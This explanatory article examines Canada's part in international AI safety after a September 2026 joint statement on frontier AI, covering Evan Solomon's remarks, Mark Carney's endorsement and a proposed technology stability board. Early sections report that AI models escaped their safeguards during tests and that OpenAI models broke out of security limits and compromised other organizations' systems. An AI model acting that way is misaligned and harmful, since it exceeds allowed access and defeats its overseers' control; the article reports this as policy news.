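# Canada's role in international AI safety after the September 2026 joint statement, as Evan Solomon described it

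## What did Canada sign in September 2026?

In September 2026, Canada joined 19 other countries and the European Commission in calling for tighter control of the most capable AI models. Two days later, reporters asked its AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading that effort, and he pointed to legislation at home. His answer seemed more modest than what Prime Minister Mark Carney had been doing. Carney had signed the call himself and had been talking to other leaders about a new global body for AI safety.

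Carney, prime minister since March 2025, picks the cabinet and speaks for Canada when leaders meet, so a statement among leaders carries his name. Solomon is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, a post Carney created in May 2025. He looks after federal AI policy, which covers bills, public research funding and talks with his counterparts in other countries. International AI safety therefore falls to both men. On 22 September, the day before Solomon spoke with reporters, The Canadian Press had already reported that he had raised the idea of an international AI safety organization with his foreign counterparts (*Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

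### The risks and the alarm behind them

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the joint statement. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026) that Carney had agreed to take part within ten minutes of a text message from Støre. The statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has fewer than 250 words before the names begin. It covers frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

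The signatories write that the rapid development of these models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They say AI systems have recently got around the safeguards placed on them in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They add that leading scientists and executives fear development could outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks. They also worry that stronger oversight might widen the gap between countries that benefit from AI and countries that do not. They do not mention extinction, weapons or lost jobs, or use the word "superintelligence".

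The sentence about AI systems escaping their safeguards refers to incidents from that year. *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (Nicolaï, 2026), a Dutch senator's written questions to his government, concerns incidents in which models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke through their security limits during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study risks from AI, published a brief independent investigation the same day. In December 2024, the Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had written that AI able to take control over people was for the time being no threat to national security. Nicolaï asked whether that still held.

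In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, warned publicly about the speed of development. The Dutch daily NRC, cited in Nicolaï's footnotes, reported on 12 September that a senior Anthropic figure was urging AI companies to slow down while they still could, and on 13 September that rival companies agreed to a striking degree that development should be slower and supervised. In an interview with the news agency NTB, published as Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. By 17 September, The Canadian Press was explaining the debate, and Canada's place in it, to readers in BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat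 from AI?* (2026).

### What the signatories ask for

The joint statement has three numbered requests, each with a different addressee.

In the first, the signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include independent evaluation and "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Such testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it. Qualified evaluators should get "sufficient" access to judge the risks, but the signatories don't say how much access that is or who decides which evaluators are qualified. "Mandatory" is the strongest word in the document, yet they name no regulator, law or penalty to enforce it. A company that wrote a testing rule into its own policy and followed it could fairly claim to have done what they ask. A duty to test before release also would not by itself have prevented the OpenAI incidents, in which models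 broke into outside systems while the company was testing them. Preventing that would take rules on how to contain a model during testing, and the text has none.

In their second request, the signatories ask governments and regional organizations to develop and coordinate common standards, and to share reports of serious safety incidents so that authorities in each country learn of failures in the others. The signatories also want these bodies to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. This last part follows from the worry about a widening gap. It may also help explain why Kenya, Moldova and Kazakhstan signed a document about models that companies elsewhere build.

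In the third request the signatories turn to the member states of the United Nations, who should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would be able to do three things:

- set standards;
- "enable verification", that is, make it possible for outsiders to check that a developer or a country is doing what it has said or agreed to do;
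- convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers an agreed response.

These are weaker powers than some of the coverage implied. An institution can enable verification by supplying methods or trained people and leave the checking to others, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, a report for The Next Web, described a body that would "verify compliance". Convening states means calling a meeting. The signatories do not propose letting the institution inspect laboratories, fine companies or halt training runs, and they leave the thresholds for someone else to set. They "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on frontier risks without naming any, so they neither endorse nor exclude the "technology stability" board that Carney was proposing at the time.

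### Does any of it bind Canada?

The joint statement Canada signed in September 2026 is not a treaty. A treaty creates legal duties because the states that conclude it intend it to, and they normally show this by writing down what each of them must do and how the agreement comes into force. The joint statement has no such provisions. Its operative verbs are "welcome" and "call for". The closest it comes to a commitment is a sentence in which the signatories write that "we" must address the risks and strengthen oversight, with no deadline, budget or means of checking. Carney's signature did not change the rules for companies training models in Toronto.

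The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". That is a possible reading of "mandatory" testing, though the joint statement does not use the word "binding". In any case, urging binding rules for companies is different from agreeing to be bound by a rule.

To "explore" an idea requires very little of a government, which can hold a meeting or commission a paper and then decide against the idea in good faith. Canada had used the same verb in a March 2026 joint statement with Norway, published by the Norwegian government (2026), in which ministers of the two countries "committed to explore" working together in several areas, including frontier models with safety built into the design. That was also a soft promise, but the ministers made it on their own behalf and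 listed the areas. In September, the leaders called on all UN member states to explore. Canada is one of them, so Carney was in effect asking his own government too, and no single government has to go first.

Stubb evidently wanted more than the statement asks for. In the press release that accompanied the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he encouraged UN members to take action so that international bodies with these powers would exist. Støre said in the same release that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The statement's three requests include neither point. A stronger text probably could not have been signed within days by leaders as far apart as Merz, Tokayev and Ruto.

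Canada made a political commitment. Carney is on record as wanting independent evaluation, shared incident reports and at least a serious look at a new institution, and anyone who thinks his government is doing too little about these can point to his signature.

### Who signed, and when

The Finnish president's office dates the text to Monday 21 September 2026, and AFP also reported it as Monday's news. The Canadian Press placed it on Tuesday the 22nd, in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The Dutch government put out its own copy that day, which may be where the later date comes from. The earlier one is right for the launch. These were the signatories on 21 September:

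| Country or body | Signatory |
|---|---|
| Norway | Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister |
| Finland | Alexander Stubb, president; Petteri Orpo, prime minister |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese, prime minister |
| Bahrain | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani, foreign minister |
| Canada | Mark Carney, prime minister |
| Denmark | Mette Frederiksen, prime minister |
| Estonia | Kristen Michal, prime minister |
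| European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen, president |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz, chancellor |
| Iceland | Kristrún Frostadóttir, prime minister |
| Ireland | Micheál Martin, prime minister |
| Kazakhstan | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, president |
| Kenya | William Ruto, president |
| Latvia | Edgars Rinkēvičs, president |
| Moldova | Maia Sandu, president |
| Netherlands | Rob Jetten, prime minister |
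| Singapore | Lawrence Wong, prime minister |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez, prime minister |
| South Africa | Cyril Ramaphosa, president |
| Türkiye | Hakan Fidan, foreign minister |
| United Arab Emirates | Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy prime minister and foreign minister |

The joint statement has 22 signatories from 20 countries, because Finland has two and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Finnish press release gives the same total, and The Canadian Press correctly reported 20 countries.

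The other figures appear to be miscounts of the same list. Stanciuc, working from the Dutch copy, gave 21 countries plus the Commission. Without von der Leyen, the list has 21 names, but two are from Finland, so it covers 20 countries. A late signature between Monday and Tuesday could also explain the figure, since the statement stayed open to other leaders, but Stanciuc mentions no country missing from the Finnish list. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) has 21 in the headline and 22 in the web address, presumably because someone first counted names. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly gives "over 20 leaders".

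### Who did not sign

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. Italy did not sign either, so Canada and Germany were the only members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, to sign at the launch. This made Carney's signature more significant than being one of twenty would suggest.

The absent governments had different positions. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. The signatories had addressed their request for an institution to the UN's members, so China could, at least on paper, take part later.

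In his speech to the General Assembly on Tuesday 22 September, President Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would not accept. The Canadian Press dated the joint statement to the same day, but the Finnish date is a day earlier, which would mean the text was already public when he spoke. His refusal matters more than the other absences because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models and staff had prompted the alarm, are both American. The signatories can share incident reports without Washington, but they have no obvious way to make an American company give outside evaluators access to an unreleased model.

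The companies sounded more willing than their president. On 23 September the heads of major AI firms appealed to the UN to regulate AI, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had already welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Aguirre (2026) welcomed the world leaders' calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

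## What exactly did Solomon say about Canada's role?

Solomon was asked whether Canada was leading on 16 and 23 September 2026, and he did not answer yes or no either time. The Canadian Press reported that he "suggested" Canada was not leading internationally, but he did not say so. The news agency added that line to its story about two hours after publishing an earlier version without it.

### Montreal, 16 September

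Solomon was first asked about Canada's role on Wednesday 16 September, when he was in Montreal for the AI conference All In. Earlier that week, Carney had told Bloomberg that a "technology stability board" would make sense. He meant an international body for AI safety modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries and others coordinate financial regulation. Asked whether Canada would lead the effort, Solomon said that Carney had talked to other leaders about the idea, according to a paraphrase in The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The article quotes him as saying that these were not conversations "coming out of thin air", nor ones that "one country is trying to take credit for".

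A government can decline credit and still lead, and one that wants others to join its project has good reason not to claim it as its own. Still, the question gave Solomon an easy chance to say yes, and other politicians that day were more willing to claim a leading role. In France, Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was "in the position to shape global efforts" on AI and named Canada among the partners Europe wanted to work with.

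He also did not directly answer another question in Montreal, about whether AI posed an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He said that the government took all the risks seriously, that such warnings were not new and that "we've already taken a lot of action as these models move towards the frontier". His example was the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that researches the risks of advanced AI and had received $50 million in the recent national AI strategy. Most of his announcements that day were about domestic policy. Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, reported the assurance he gave at the same conference about a new domestic regulator.

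### The G7 and the G20, 18 to 22 September

By Tuesday 22 September, Solomon was making the case to other governments himself. He said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about establishing the board, and on Friday the 18th with other G20 countries about "the issue". "The issue" is the reporter's phrase and could mean the board or AI safety in general. BNN Bloomberg's story that day contained almost none of Solomon's own words, and its only quotation marks are around the board's name.

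A longer French report from the same agency, L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026), has Solomon saying that the board would evaluate models before their release and make sure they were "conformes", or fit for their function. Only "conformes" is quoted directly. This role already goes beyond what the signatories of the joint statement had asked for, which was an international institution that could "enable" verification. The French report also says, as the English one does not, that nobody had yet set up or announced such a body.

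Its headline is less cautious. In the English version, the minister says he is working with the G7 to set up an organization, while in the French version the G7 itself is working to set one up. Solomon had described only a conversation, and the BNN Bloomberg story includes no reply from any of the ministers he spoke to. The G7 includes the United States, and Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN that same day.

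Solomon lobbied a fair amount for the board, raising the idea with two groups of countries in five days. That is not quite the same as bringing those countries together, since France chaired the G7 in 2026 and the United States chaired the G20.

### Ottawa, 23 September

Solomon made his most widely quoted remarks on Wednesday 23 September, two days after the launch of the joint statement. He was speaking to reporters in Ottawa on his way into caucus, the closed meeting of the governing party's members of Parliament. Ministers tend to give short answers on the way in.

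Anja Karadeglija, a reporter for the agency, had a first version out by 12:22 p.m. Eastern time. It is very short. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) contains two fragments of Solomon's speech about Canada's role, "advocating alongside our partners" and "very leading". The rest is paraphrase, and runs in this order:

- Solomon had met his international counterparts after Carney spoke to other leaders about the board.
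- When someone asked whether Canada was taking a leadership role in those efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on AI chatbots.
- He also said Canada was taking a "very leading" role by investing $150 million in the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI who is trying to build a safer kind of it.

The reporter's question is also paraphrased, and its exact wording matters. "Is Canada leading the talks on the board?" and "Is Canada showing leadership on AI safety?" invite different answers, and an answer to the second could naturally mention a bill and a grant.

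The next version, which BNN Bloomberg published at 2:39 p.m., quotes Solomon at greater length. He said Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners to work together to set up...regulation" on the safety and reliability of AI. The agency's ellipsis falls just where he was saying what he wanted to set up, and the French translation has a gap in the same place, so neither version shows whether he named the board in that sentence. If he was thinking of regulation, bringing up domestic legislation next was less evasive than it looks.

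This version also has the new sentence, in which Karadeglija's agency wrote that Solomon had said Canada was working with other countries but "suggested the government isn't taking a leading role internationally". The agency kept its description of the leadership question but changed the story around it. The noon version was about Solomon, while the afternoon version opens with the joint statement and Trump's rejection of global rules and mentions Solomon further down. A writer who has to fit a minister's vague answer into one line of a broader story will want to say what it meant.

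L'Écho de Laval's *Le Canada travaille avec des partenaires sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), posted at 3:26 p.m., opens with the inference. It says Solomon "a laissé entendre" (hinted) that the government was not playing "un rôle de premier plan" (a front-rank role) on the world stage. This is harsher than saying Canada isn't the leader, because several countries can be in the front rank at once. The article also translates "very leading" as "très prépondérant", which is closer to "very dominant". In the French version, Solomon therefore hints in the opening paragraph that Canada is not a major player and later calls its role dominant.

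### Four things "leading" can mean

Solomon and the person asking may have meant different things by leadership on AI safety. A country can lead by proposing an idea that others take up, by convening other countries, by paying for the work or by legislating first at home, and it can succeed at any one of these without the others.

| Meaning of "leading" | Example from September 2026 | Did the question on 23 September concern it? | Did Solomon's answer? |
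|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an idea | Carney's technology stability board | Yes | No |
| Convening other countries | Stubb and Støre gathering signatures for the joint statement | Yes | No |
| Paying for the work | Canada's $150 million for Bengio's research | No | Yes |
| Legislating first at home | Canada's proposed chatbot rules | Not directly | Yes |

The Canadian Press reported the question as being about "those efforts", which in the sentence before were the talks on setting up the board, so the role is proposing and, above all, convening. Some people outside government had also hoped Canada would convene. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a closed meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa about the second International AI Safety Report, whose production Bengio oversaw. Policy advisers and advocates there wanted "middle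 powers", countries with diplomatic and economic weight that are not great powers, to shape the rules together, potentially with Canada in the lead. They worried that the United States was not acting in good faith on AI safety.

Solomon answered by citing laws and money. The money reasonably supports a claim that Canada leads in some way, though it shares that lead, since its $150 million is half of the joint investment of up to $300 million with Germany that he had announced a week earlier. The laws support the claim less well. The chatbot rules were still proposals, and Canada could hardly be first with a general AI law because the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024. Canada could still be early with rules for chatbots, but those are quite different from an international board that tests frontier models.

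### Does the inference hold?

The Canadian Press seems to have inferred that Solomon meant no because he didn't say yes, and there is some support for that reading. He could have said yes and pointed to the board, which his prime minister had proposed the week before and which Solomon had pressed on the G7 the day before. He talked about chatbots instead. He had also avoided the same question in Montreal, which makes a slip of the tongue unlikely, and "alongside" is how people describe an equal partner.

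But ministers dodge questions for many reasons, so a minister's failure to say yes is much weaker evidence of a no than it would be in ordinary conversation. When asked about existential risk, Solomon also avoided a direct answer and listed what his government was doing. The Canadian Press reported only that he had not answered directly, not that he had suggested AI poses no such risk. He responded to the question about leadership in the same way, so his answer should have been reported in the same way.

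At least two motives could also have led Solomon to avoid a yes even if he thought Canada was leading. One is deference to Carney, who had proposed the board and whose talks with other leaders Solomon mentioned on both occasions. A minister who announces on his way into a meeting that Canada is leading the world on the prime minister's project could be speaking out of turn. The other motive is tactical, and Solomon's own words support it better. The board would need members, and some of the governments it needed had their own plans, such as Andy Burnham's hope of brokering a global agreement. Telling them that Canada was in charge would not have helped to recruit them, and Solomon had made more or less the same point in Montreal about one country taking credit.

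Finally, Solomon claimed leadership for Canada. "Very leading" is awkward English, but it would be an odd phrase to choose if he meant to hint that Canada was following. It may have come to mind because Bengio was due to address the UN Security Council that day. By 15 October, his department was also using "Canada's global AI leadership" in the title of a press release, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2026), though there it may well have meant the AI industry more than AI safety.

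The inference goes too far. Solomon would not claim that Canada was leading the international effort, and a reporter who heard his tone and pauses could reasonably find that telling. But writing that he "suggested" Canada was not leading turns a missing answer into a negative one. "Declined to say whether Canada was leading" would have been accurate. The noon version is the better guide to the exchange because it gives just the question and his reply.

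## How did Carney come to endorse the statement, and what did he discuss with Macron?

Carney agreed to join by text message within minutes of Støre asking him, on or around Sunday 20 September 2026. That Sunday, he had lunch with Emmanuel Macron on a French island off Newfoundland. Zeff and colleagues reported both events together in the Wall Street Journal and described "an emerging alliance" between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway. Macron did not sign at the launch, however, so the alliance was looser than that phrase suggests. Very little is public about what he and Carney said to each other about AI.

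### Støre's text message

Støre wrote to Carney, by then an "increasingly familiar contact" on his phone, hoping he would join a plan for regulating AI. Støre says Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Støre is the only source for this exchange, and he had some reason to make it sound good, since he and Stubb were still asking other leaders to sign. But Carney's name was on the list that Monday, which confirms that he agreed to join.

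There was little time for anyone to negotiate. Zeff and colleagues place the exchange "around the same time" as the lunch with Macron. NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, had a story about the launch online before noon Ottawa time on Monday (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Little more than a day may have passed between the invitation and the launch.

It is less clear what Carney agreed to. The Journal calls it a "nascent plan", so he may have agreed before the text was final, or before he had read it. Ten minutes is enough to decide whether to join, but a prime minister would normally leave the line-by-line reading to staff. Norwegian and Canadian officials could have exchanged drafts before the leaders texted, or in the hours afterwards.

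Still, there is no sign that Canada changed the wording. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, working from a press release by Støre's office, credit the initiative to Støre and Stubb. The text also doesn't mention Carney's technology stability board, which would have been the obvious addition if his staff had sent edits. This is weak evidence, because a text meant for some twenty governments is a poor place to promote one leader's project. Canada most likely accepted the text largely as written.

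The speed shows that Carney was willing, and that he trusted Støre enough not to ask for time, though he had reason to. He was already in a bitter dispute with Trump over trade and Canadian sovereignty, and Trump had been writing online that the AI scare was a "Hoax" and that he was the "Hoax Buster", as The Canadian Press reported on 17 September. A more cautious prime minister might have wanted to know first who else was signing and how Washington would react.

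Carney's quick agreement doesn't mean he had a plan for carrying out the statement, and the Norwegians were not sure what it would achieve either. When an NRK interviewer asked that Monday what such an appeal changes, Norway's digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, replied "det kan du si", roughly "you may well ask". He then argued that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced work.

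By Wednesday 23 September, Støre had also met Carney in person, and he spoke to the Journal from Ottawa after a day of meetings with him. Støre said that some leaders step forward and ask where they can take responsibility together, whereas he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. He presumably counted Carney among the leaders who step forward, but his remarks don't show whether the two of them decided anything about the statement's requests.

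### What Carney had already heard

Carney was already familiar with the subject when Støre raised it. In June, at the G7 summit in Évian, France, the heads of AI companies had pitched the leaders on a forum where democratic countries could work out standards for advanced models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that Carney had likened such a forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Carney made the same comparison again in September.

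The leaders at Évian were worried about access to AI models as well as their safety. On the Saturday before the summit, Anthropic announced it was cutting off access to its two most capable models because the US government would not let foreigners use them. The G7 leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and discussed an arrangement to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use American models, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Lehane said the hope was that common standards would help countries keep their access. For a country like Canada, keeping that access was a practical reason to want an international AI safety body, apart from preventing catastrophe.

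On Wednesday 16 September, Carney was in France to hear Ursula von der Leyen give her State of the Union address, the yearly speech in which the president of the European Commission sets out its priorities. She called for "pacing" the development of frontier AI models because of how disruptive they could be, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Several chief executives of the main AI laboratories had just called for a slower pace, and she said she would invite the laboratories to discuss how Europe could support the industry's own pacing efforts.

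Von der Leyen said Europe would do more with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others". She wanted to work with them on "model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security and much more", according to The Canadian Press. Early warning means spotting a dangerous ability before it does harm. Her remarks did not commit Canada to anything. That week, the EU was seeking closer ties with Canada in nearly every area, including through an offer to make it the bloc's first "associate member".

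But it does help explain the ten minutes. The joint statement, which von der Leyen also signed, includes both evaluation and verification. A few days earlier, Carney had heard one of the partners he most wanted to keep close give a speech in favour of them. Canada had also agreed with Norway in March to explore working together on safer frontier models. By the time Støre texted, a refusal would have been harder for Carney to explain than an endorsement.

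### Lunch on Saint-Pierre

Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon is a French archipelago about 25 kilometres from Newfoundland, with some 5,800 inhabitants. Carney's visit on 20 September was the first official one by a Canadian prime minister. Morrison (2026), in *Carney heading to Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon for meeting with Macron*, a story for The Canadian Press, called the meeting "mostly symbolic", with a working lunch followed by a wreath-laying at a memorial to the volunteers of Free France. Both leaders had Trump in mind. He had repeatedly threatened to annex Canada, and on the Monday before the visit he had posted a map on which the American flag covered Canada and the French islands.

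AI regulation was not on the agenda that Carney's office published a week before the visit. *Prime Minister Carney to visit Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon to strengthen ties with France* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed aerospace, energy, critical minerals, quantum technology, satellites and supercomputing. It mentioned AI only in a quotation from Carney, who named it with minerals and energy as an area where he and Macron were deepening the relationship. Macron did not bring up AI regulation either in the arrival remarks on Saturday that the Associated Press reported in *Macron and Carney to hold talks* (ABC News, 2026). He talked about trade, defence and shipping more liquefied natural gas to Europe's Atlantic coast while the Iran war was disrupting supplies.

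*Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the official summary that Carney's office released after the lunch, has two sentences on AI. According to the first, the two leaders built on the discussions at Évian and emphasized that leading AI nations, "of which Canada and France are two", must collaborate. According to the second, Carney underscored Canada's role as a reliable partner in the responsible development of emerging technologies. The summary does not include the word "regulation" or any reference to the statement that Støre and Stubb were about to launch. Given what the G7 leaders had discussed at Évian, "collaborate" could refer to safety standards, access to American models, or both.

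Speaking to the press beside Macron, Carney said more plainly that Canada, France, the United States and China, four nations at the forefront of AI, needed to join forces to get proper regulation and make sure the technology was safe and effective, according to an AFP story in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, *França, Canadá, EUA e China devem "unir forças" por uma IA "segura"* (2026). In AFP's English account of the same news conference, *France's Macron, Canada's Carney announce closer ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026), Macron promised closer ties on fishing, security and energy, and only Carney made the proposal on AI.

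Of the four countries Carney named, only Canada signed the joint statement. So at about the same time, he was backing both Støre and Stubb's broad group of willing governments, which lacked the two countries that matter most for frontier models, and a small group that included those two whether or not they were willing. He could reasonably want both groups, since a wide coalition can put pressure on the countries outside it. But the four-country group needed Trump, who rejected international control of AI two days later.

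Zeff and colleagues report that Carney and Macron discussed AI regulation in private, and Carney's public remarks make this plausible. The public record does not show whether Carney mentioned Støre's plan over lunch or asked Macron to sign, or what Macron thought of a technology stability board. They probably did not settle anything on AI that day, because Carney's office announced the results they did reach. On space, for example, it said the two leaders had directed their agencies, defence ministries and industries to develop and share launch systems and ground stations. On AI, it said only that countries must collaborate.

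Carney and Macron had usually handled AI this way too. After an earlier meeting in Paris, the Canadian Prime Minister's office listed "responsible and safe artificial intelligence", critical minerals and clean energy as areas for closer defence and commercial ties. The Prime Minister's summary of their May 2026 meeting in Yerevan listed AI among the "priority sectors" for trade and investment. The lunch on Saint-Pierre was probably not a negotiation over AI controls.

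### What France wanted

As the General Assembly approached, Macron's government called on the UN Security Council to focus on AI and security, Zeff and colleagues report. The Council is responsible for international peace and security, and it can bind every member state, which neither the General Assembly nor a joint statement can do. Any of its five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France, can veto a resolution.

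None of the five permanent members signed the joint statement at its launch. France was therefore raising the question with the governments that Støre and Stubb had not won over, in the Security Council, where Canada had no seat. The drawback is that a Council debate commits its members to nothing, while a binding decision on frontier models would have needed the United States to support it or at least abstain.

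There were also doubts in Paris about slowing AI down. On 16 September, the same day as von der Leyen's speech, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that calls for a slowdown served the interests of American AI companies. The Canadian Press quoted him as saying that the calls were now coming from "those at the top of the class". He suspected that the leading companies wanted a slowdown to protect their lead. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, voiced a similar suspicion that day on a panel with Solomon in Montreal, accusing a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them".

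Lescure's argument does not really apply to the joint statement, whose signatories do not ask for a slowdown. At the launch, Stubb said people could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was the best way forward. But Støre and von der Leyen were openly talking about pace, and a French minister who distrusted talk of a slowdown could have seen the statement as a first step towards one.

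That explanation for Macron's absence from the list is a guess. He may just as well have preferred to work through the G7, which France was chairing, and the Security Council, where it had a veto, rather than sign a text that two smaller countries had written. He and Carney agreed on the island to continue their discussions in New York that week, and on 9 November their offices published a text of their own, the Paris Call, which Carney's office released as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

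## What is the technology stability board that Carney proposed, and how would it work?

The technology stability board would be an international body through which governments coordinate their response to the risks of frontier AI models. Carney has described it only in outline, mostly by comparing it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired for seven years. Solomon later added the role of evaluating products before they go on sale, which the FSB has never had.

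### What Carney and Solomon have said about it

Carney proposed the board in an interview with Bloomberg in the week of 14 September 2026. He said the world needed international coordination on AI and that a board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense". The Canadian Press quoted the same sentence more fully, including the words "ultimately" and "in our view". "Ultimately" suggests that he saw the board as an eventual goal, perhaps after looser arrangements, and "in our view" suggests that he was giving his government's position.

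As early as June, Carney likened the forum that AI companies were pitching at Évian to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). That month he also compared Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of its two most capable models to the 2008 financial crisis. Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, reported that he saw a danger in relying too heavily on a few AI models. In 2008 the failure of a few large firms spread because so many others depended on them. Hospitals, banks and ministries that all use the same model would have a similar problem if it stopped working.

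Carney has used the comparison to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for two different dangers, without saying which he would put first. One is losing access to models, as happened in June when Washington cut foreigners off from two of them. The other is losing control of models, which the leaders who signed the September joint statement feared. A board focused on access would try to keep models available, while one focused on control would sometimes want to keep a model off the market.

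On 22 September, Solomon said the board would evaluate models before their release. The next day, BNN Bloomberg described it as a board "to regulate AI", though these were the reporter's words and the FSB itself doesn't regulate anyone. In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He proposed methods for monitoring AI and a way to share lessons from incidents, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reported from AFP's coverage. The board could take on those tasks, but governments could also do them without it.

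In their reported remarks, neither man said which countries would belong, whether companies would have seats, who would pay, or whether the board would answer to the G7, the G20 or the UN. They also did not say who would set the capability thresholds or what would happen to a model that failed an evaluation. If Carney meant the board to resemble the FSB closely, the comparison suggests answers to some of these questions.

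### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of copying the FSB for AI dates back to at least 2023, when the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in Foreign Affairs. National regulators and international standard-setters would support the board, which would try to prevent AI crises or respond to them. Their plan also included a scientific panel like the one on climate change. They wanted separate arrangements between the United States and China to keep the two countries' AI rivalry from escalating, so they did not expect the board to manage that rivalry by itself.

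Pablo Hernández de Cos made a related argument in January 2024, when he was governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the committee that writes global bank capital rules. He said AI needed a coordinated global response, called the degree of coordination that countries had kept up on financial stability "really remarkable," and thought other fields could learn from it, according to Fortune (2024). He now heads the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the FSB's secretariat.

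### How the Financial Stability Board works

The leaders of the G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at their London summit in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Banks with business in dozens of countries had failed or needed rescuing, and each national supervisor had seen only part of the trouble building up. The G7 had set up a smaller predecessor in 1999, but China, India and Brazil did not belong to it. The G20 brought them in and gave the new board a broader mandate. Carney became its chair in November 2011, when he was governor of the Bank of Canada, and stayed until late 2018, when he was governor of the Bank of England.

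The Financial Stability Board's members include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and groupings of regulators, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). It reaches about 70 more jurisdictions through six regional groups. Its representatives are central bankers, finance officials and supervisors. Canada's come from its central bank, its finance department and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canadian banks. The United States and China are both members.

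A standard usually begins with a weakness that several members have noticed. The FSB drafts rules itself or asks a specialist body to do so, most often the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and banks and others comment on the draft. All the members then have to agree on the standard, and the G20 leaders usually endorse it. Each country is then expected to write the standard into its own laws or regulations, but it has no legal obligation to do so because the FSB's charter creates no legal rights or duties.

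FSB members promise to implement the standards and to let other members check their progress. In a peer review, officials from other member countries examine what one country has done, the members discuss the findings and the FSB publishes a report. The report on Canada came out in January 2012, nearly three months after Carney became the FSB's chair.

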